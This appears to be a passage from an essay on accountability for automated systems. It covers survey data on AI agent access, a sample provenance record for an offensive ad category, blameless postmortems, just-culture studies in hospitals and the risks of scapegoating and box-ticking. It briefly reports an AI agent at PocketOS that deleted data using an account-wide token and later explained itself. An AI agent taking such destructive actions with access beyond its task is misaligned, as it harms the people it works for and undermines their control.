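Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey in which 43% of organisations let agents use a shared account and 31% let them act under an employee's identity. Some said that no identifiable person was responsible for agents' access. Most couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, so even a complete log might not show whether an agent or a person had deleted a file.

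### The record for one option

Suppose a social network turns profile answers into ad categories, as Facebook did, and one category is "Orvalian haters", after the imaginary islanders in the search example. The network's software could write this record when it creates the category.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Option | Ad category "Orvalian haters" |
| Source | "Field of study" box, 3 user profiles |
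| Rule | Profile-to-category script, version 12, fingerprint 9f3c… |
| First shown | 16 March 2026, 09:40 |
| Checks passed | Length, spelling, blocklist version 31 |
| Checks not run | Human review, screening by a language model |
| Owner | Ines Brandt, audience tools, since 2 February 2026 |
| Who can use it | Any advertiser with a verified account |
| How to withdraw it | Any duty engineer can disable it, which also stops running ads |

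Nobody has to type these records. The owner, the permitted users and the way to withdraw a category are the same for everything this generator produces, so one set of decisions covers all 50,000 records. The line that lists checks not run is especially useful, because a list of passed checks can make an option look safer than it is. However, that line can include only checks that somebody has thought of.

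The fingerprint is a code that software computes from the script itself, so it changes whenever anyone edits the script, whereas a version number changes only if someone remembers to update it. For *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) read the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and running AI systems. By default, none recorded a fingerprint for the full combination of model, instructions, tools and settings that determines an agent's behaviour, although 16 of the 27 AI platforms gave it a version number. Azarang also describes a company whose automated process approved a release based on 14 test records, all of which had a blank field where they should have identified what passed the tests.

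Records like this would have settled some of the questions about Facebook's "Jew hater" category.

| Question | Would the record answer it? |
|---|---|
| When could advertisers first buy it? | Yes |
| Who approved the use of profile answers? | Yes, if it links to the owner's approval of the source |
| Did anyone see the name beforehand? | Partly, since someone might have noticed it without a formal review |
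| Why did nobody search the list for slurs? | Only if the owner wrote down a reason |
| Who bought ads aimed at it, and did they harm anyone? | No |
| Was the owner to blame? | No, but it would show which checks the owner had accepted as sufficient |

A similar record for PocketOS's token would have shown that the company made it for managing domains and that it worked across the whole account, but not why the agent used it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent record the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one and the result. Such a record would be better evidence than the explanation Crane got from the agent afterwards, although a model's stated reasons may not be what caused the action.

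### Blameless reviews

After something goes wrong, investigators also need people to tell them what happened. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a guide for its engineers, describes a blameless review, which looks for the causes of an incident without accusing any person or team. Reviewers assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Google takes this approach because it believes people who fear punishment hide problems. One engineer's release took down a critical service for four minutes, and the engineer received two bonuses and a round of applause for reversing it quickly.

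Some evidence for this comes from hospitals. Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, trained 70 head nurses in Cairo in "just culture", which treats honest mistakes differently from recklessness. Afterwards, the 400 nurses in the study stayed silent less often and reported more errors, according to questionnaires. The study had no comparison group, and the hospital was already working to meet new patient safety requirements, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

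Google's assumption of good conduct is awkward when nobody chose the option. People often lacked the relevant information because they hadn't looked for it, and the main question about blame is whether they should have. Google does tell reviewers to find out why people had incomplete information, but reviewers could stop at the finding that the launch checklist didn't mention profile text, without asking who was responsible for the checklist.

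Medicine has had a similar debate. *No Blame No Gain?* (2020) argues for replacing a no-blame culture with a responsibility culture. In *Improving responses to safety incidents*, Cribb, O'Hara and Waring (2022) write that hospitals still struggle to listen to patients and families after an incident, and that advocates of just culture rarely discuss justice itself. Google shares its reviews widely among its staff, but outsiders harmed by an option may never learn what a review found.

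A company can use a blameless review to establish what happened and have managers deal with any recklessness or neglected duty in a separate process. If the generator has a named owner, managers can start by checking whether the owner carried out the agreed checks. The separation is never complete, since staff may be less candid if they expect managers to read the review or a court to order its disclosure. Managers also have to guard against hindsight. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* warns that the severity of the outcome skews people's judgement of what someone did. It may help managers to ask how they would have judged the same skipped check if it had let through only a silly T-shirt.

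Google advises teams to decide in advance which incidents require a review. Its usual triggers include lost data and service failures, which would cover the deletion at PocketOS. An ad category for anti-Semites causes neither, so a company should also require a review whenever an outsider finds a harmful option.

### Scapegoats and formalities

If managers name a junior employee as owner without giving them the power to delay a launch, that employee becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who is easy to blame for failures they had little power to prevent. One test is whether the owner can switch the generator off today without asking anyone. If not, the person who can should be the owner. Owners also need paid time for checking. If someone senior overrules an owner, the record should include the senior person's name and reasons, because that person is now responsible.

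An owner with this much power may become too cautious, because people notice harmful options but rarely notice when a useful one is missing. The company can reduce this risk by judging owners on both how much harm they prevent and how useful their generators are.

Record-keeping can also turn into a formality. Romanchuk and Bondar observe that an approval looks the same in the log whether the approver studied the change or only saw that the automated checks had passed. Adding more automated checks can make this worse, because seeing that they passed is quicker than reading the change.

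Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, and 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described staff who altered large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. But 58 said keeping records had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. The researchers recruited people through an online platform, and most had five years' experience or less, so the figures may not be typical.

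Ojewale and colleagues propose a tamper-evident record, which would expose an entry that someone had altered and changed back, but not one that was false from the start. A company can check whether an owner's approvals are reliable by slipping a few known bad entries into a list before the owner reviews it. If the owner approves them all, the earlier approvals are probably unreliable too.
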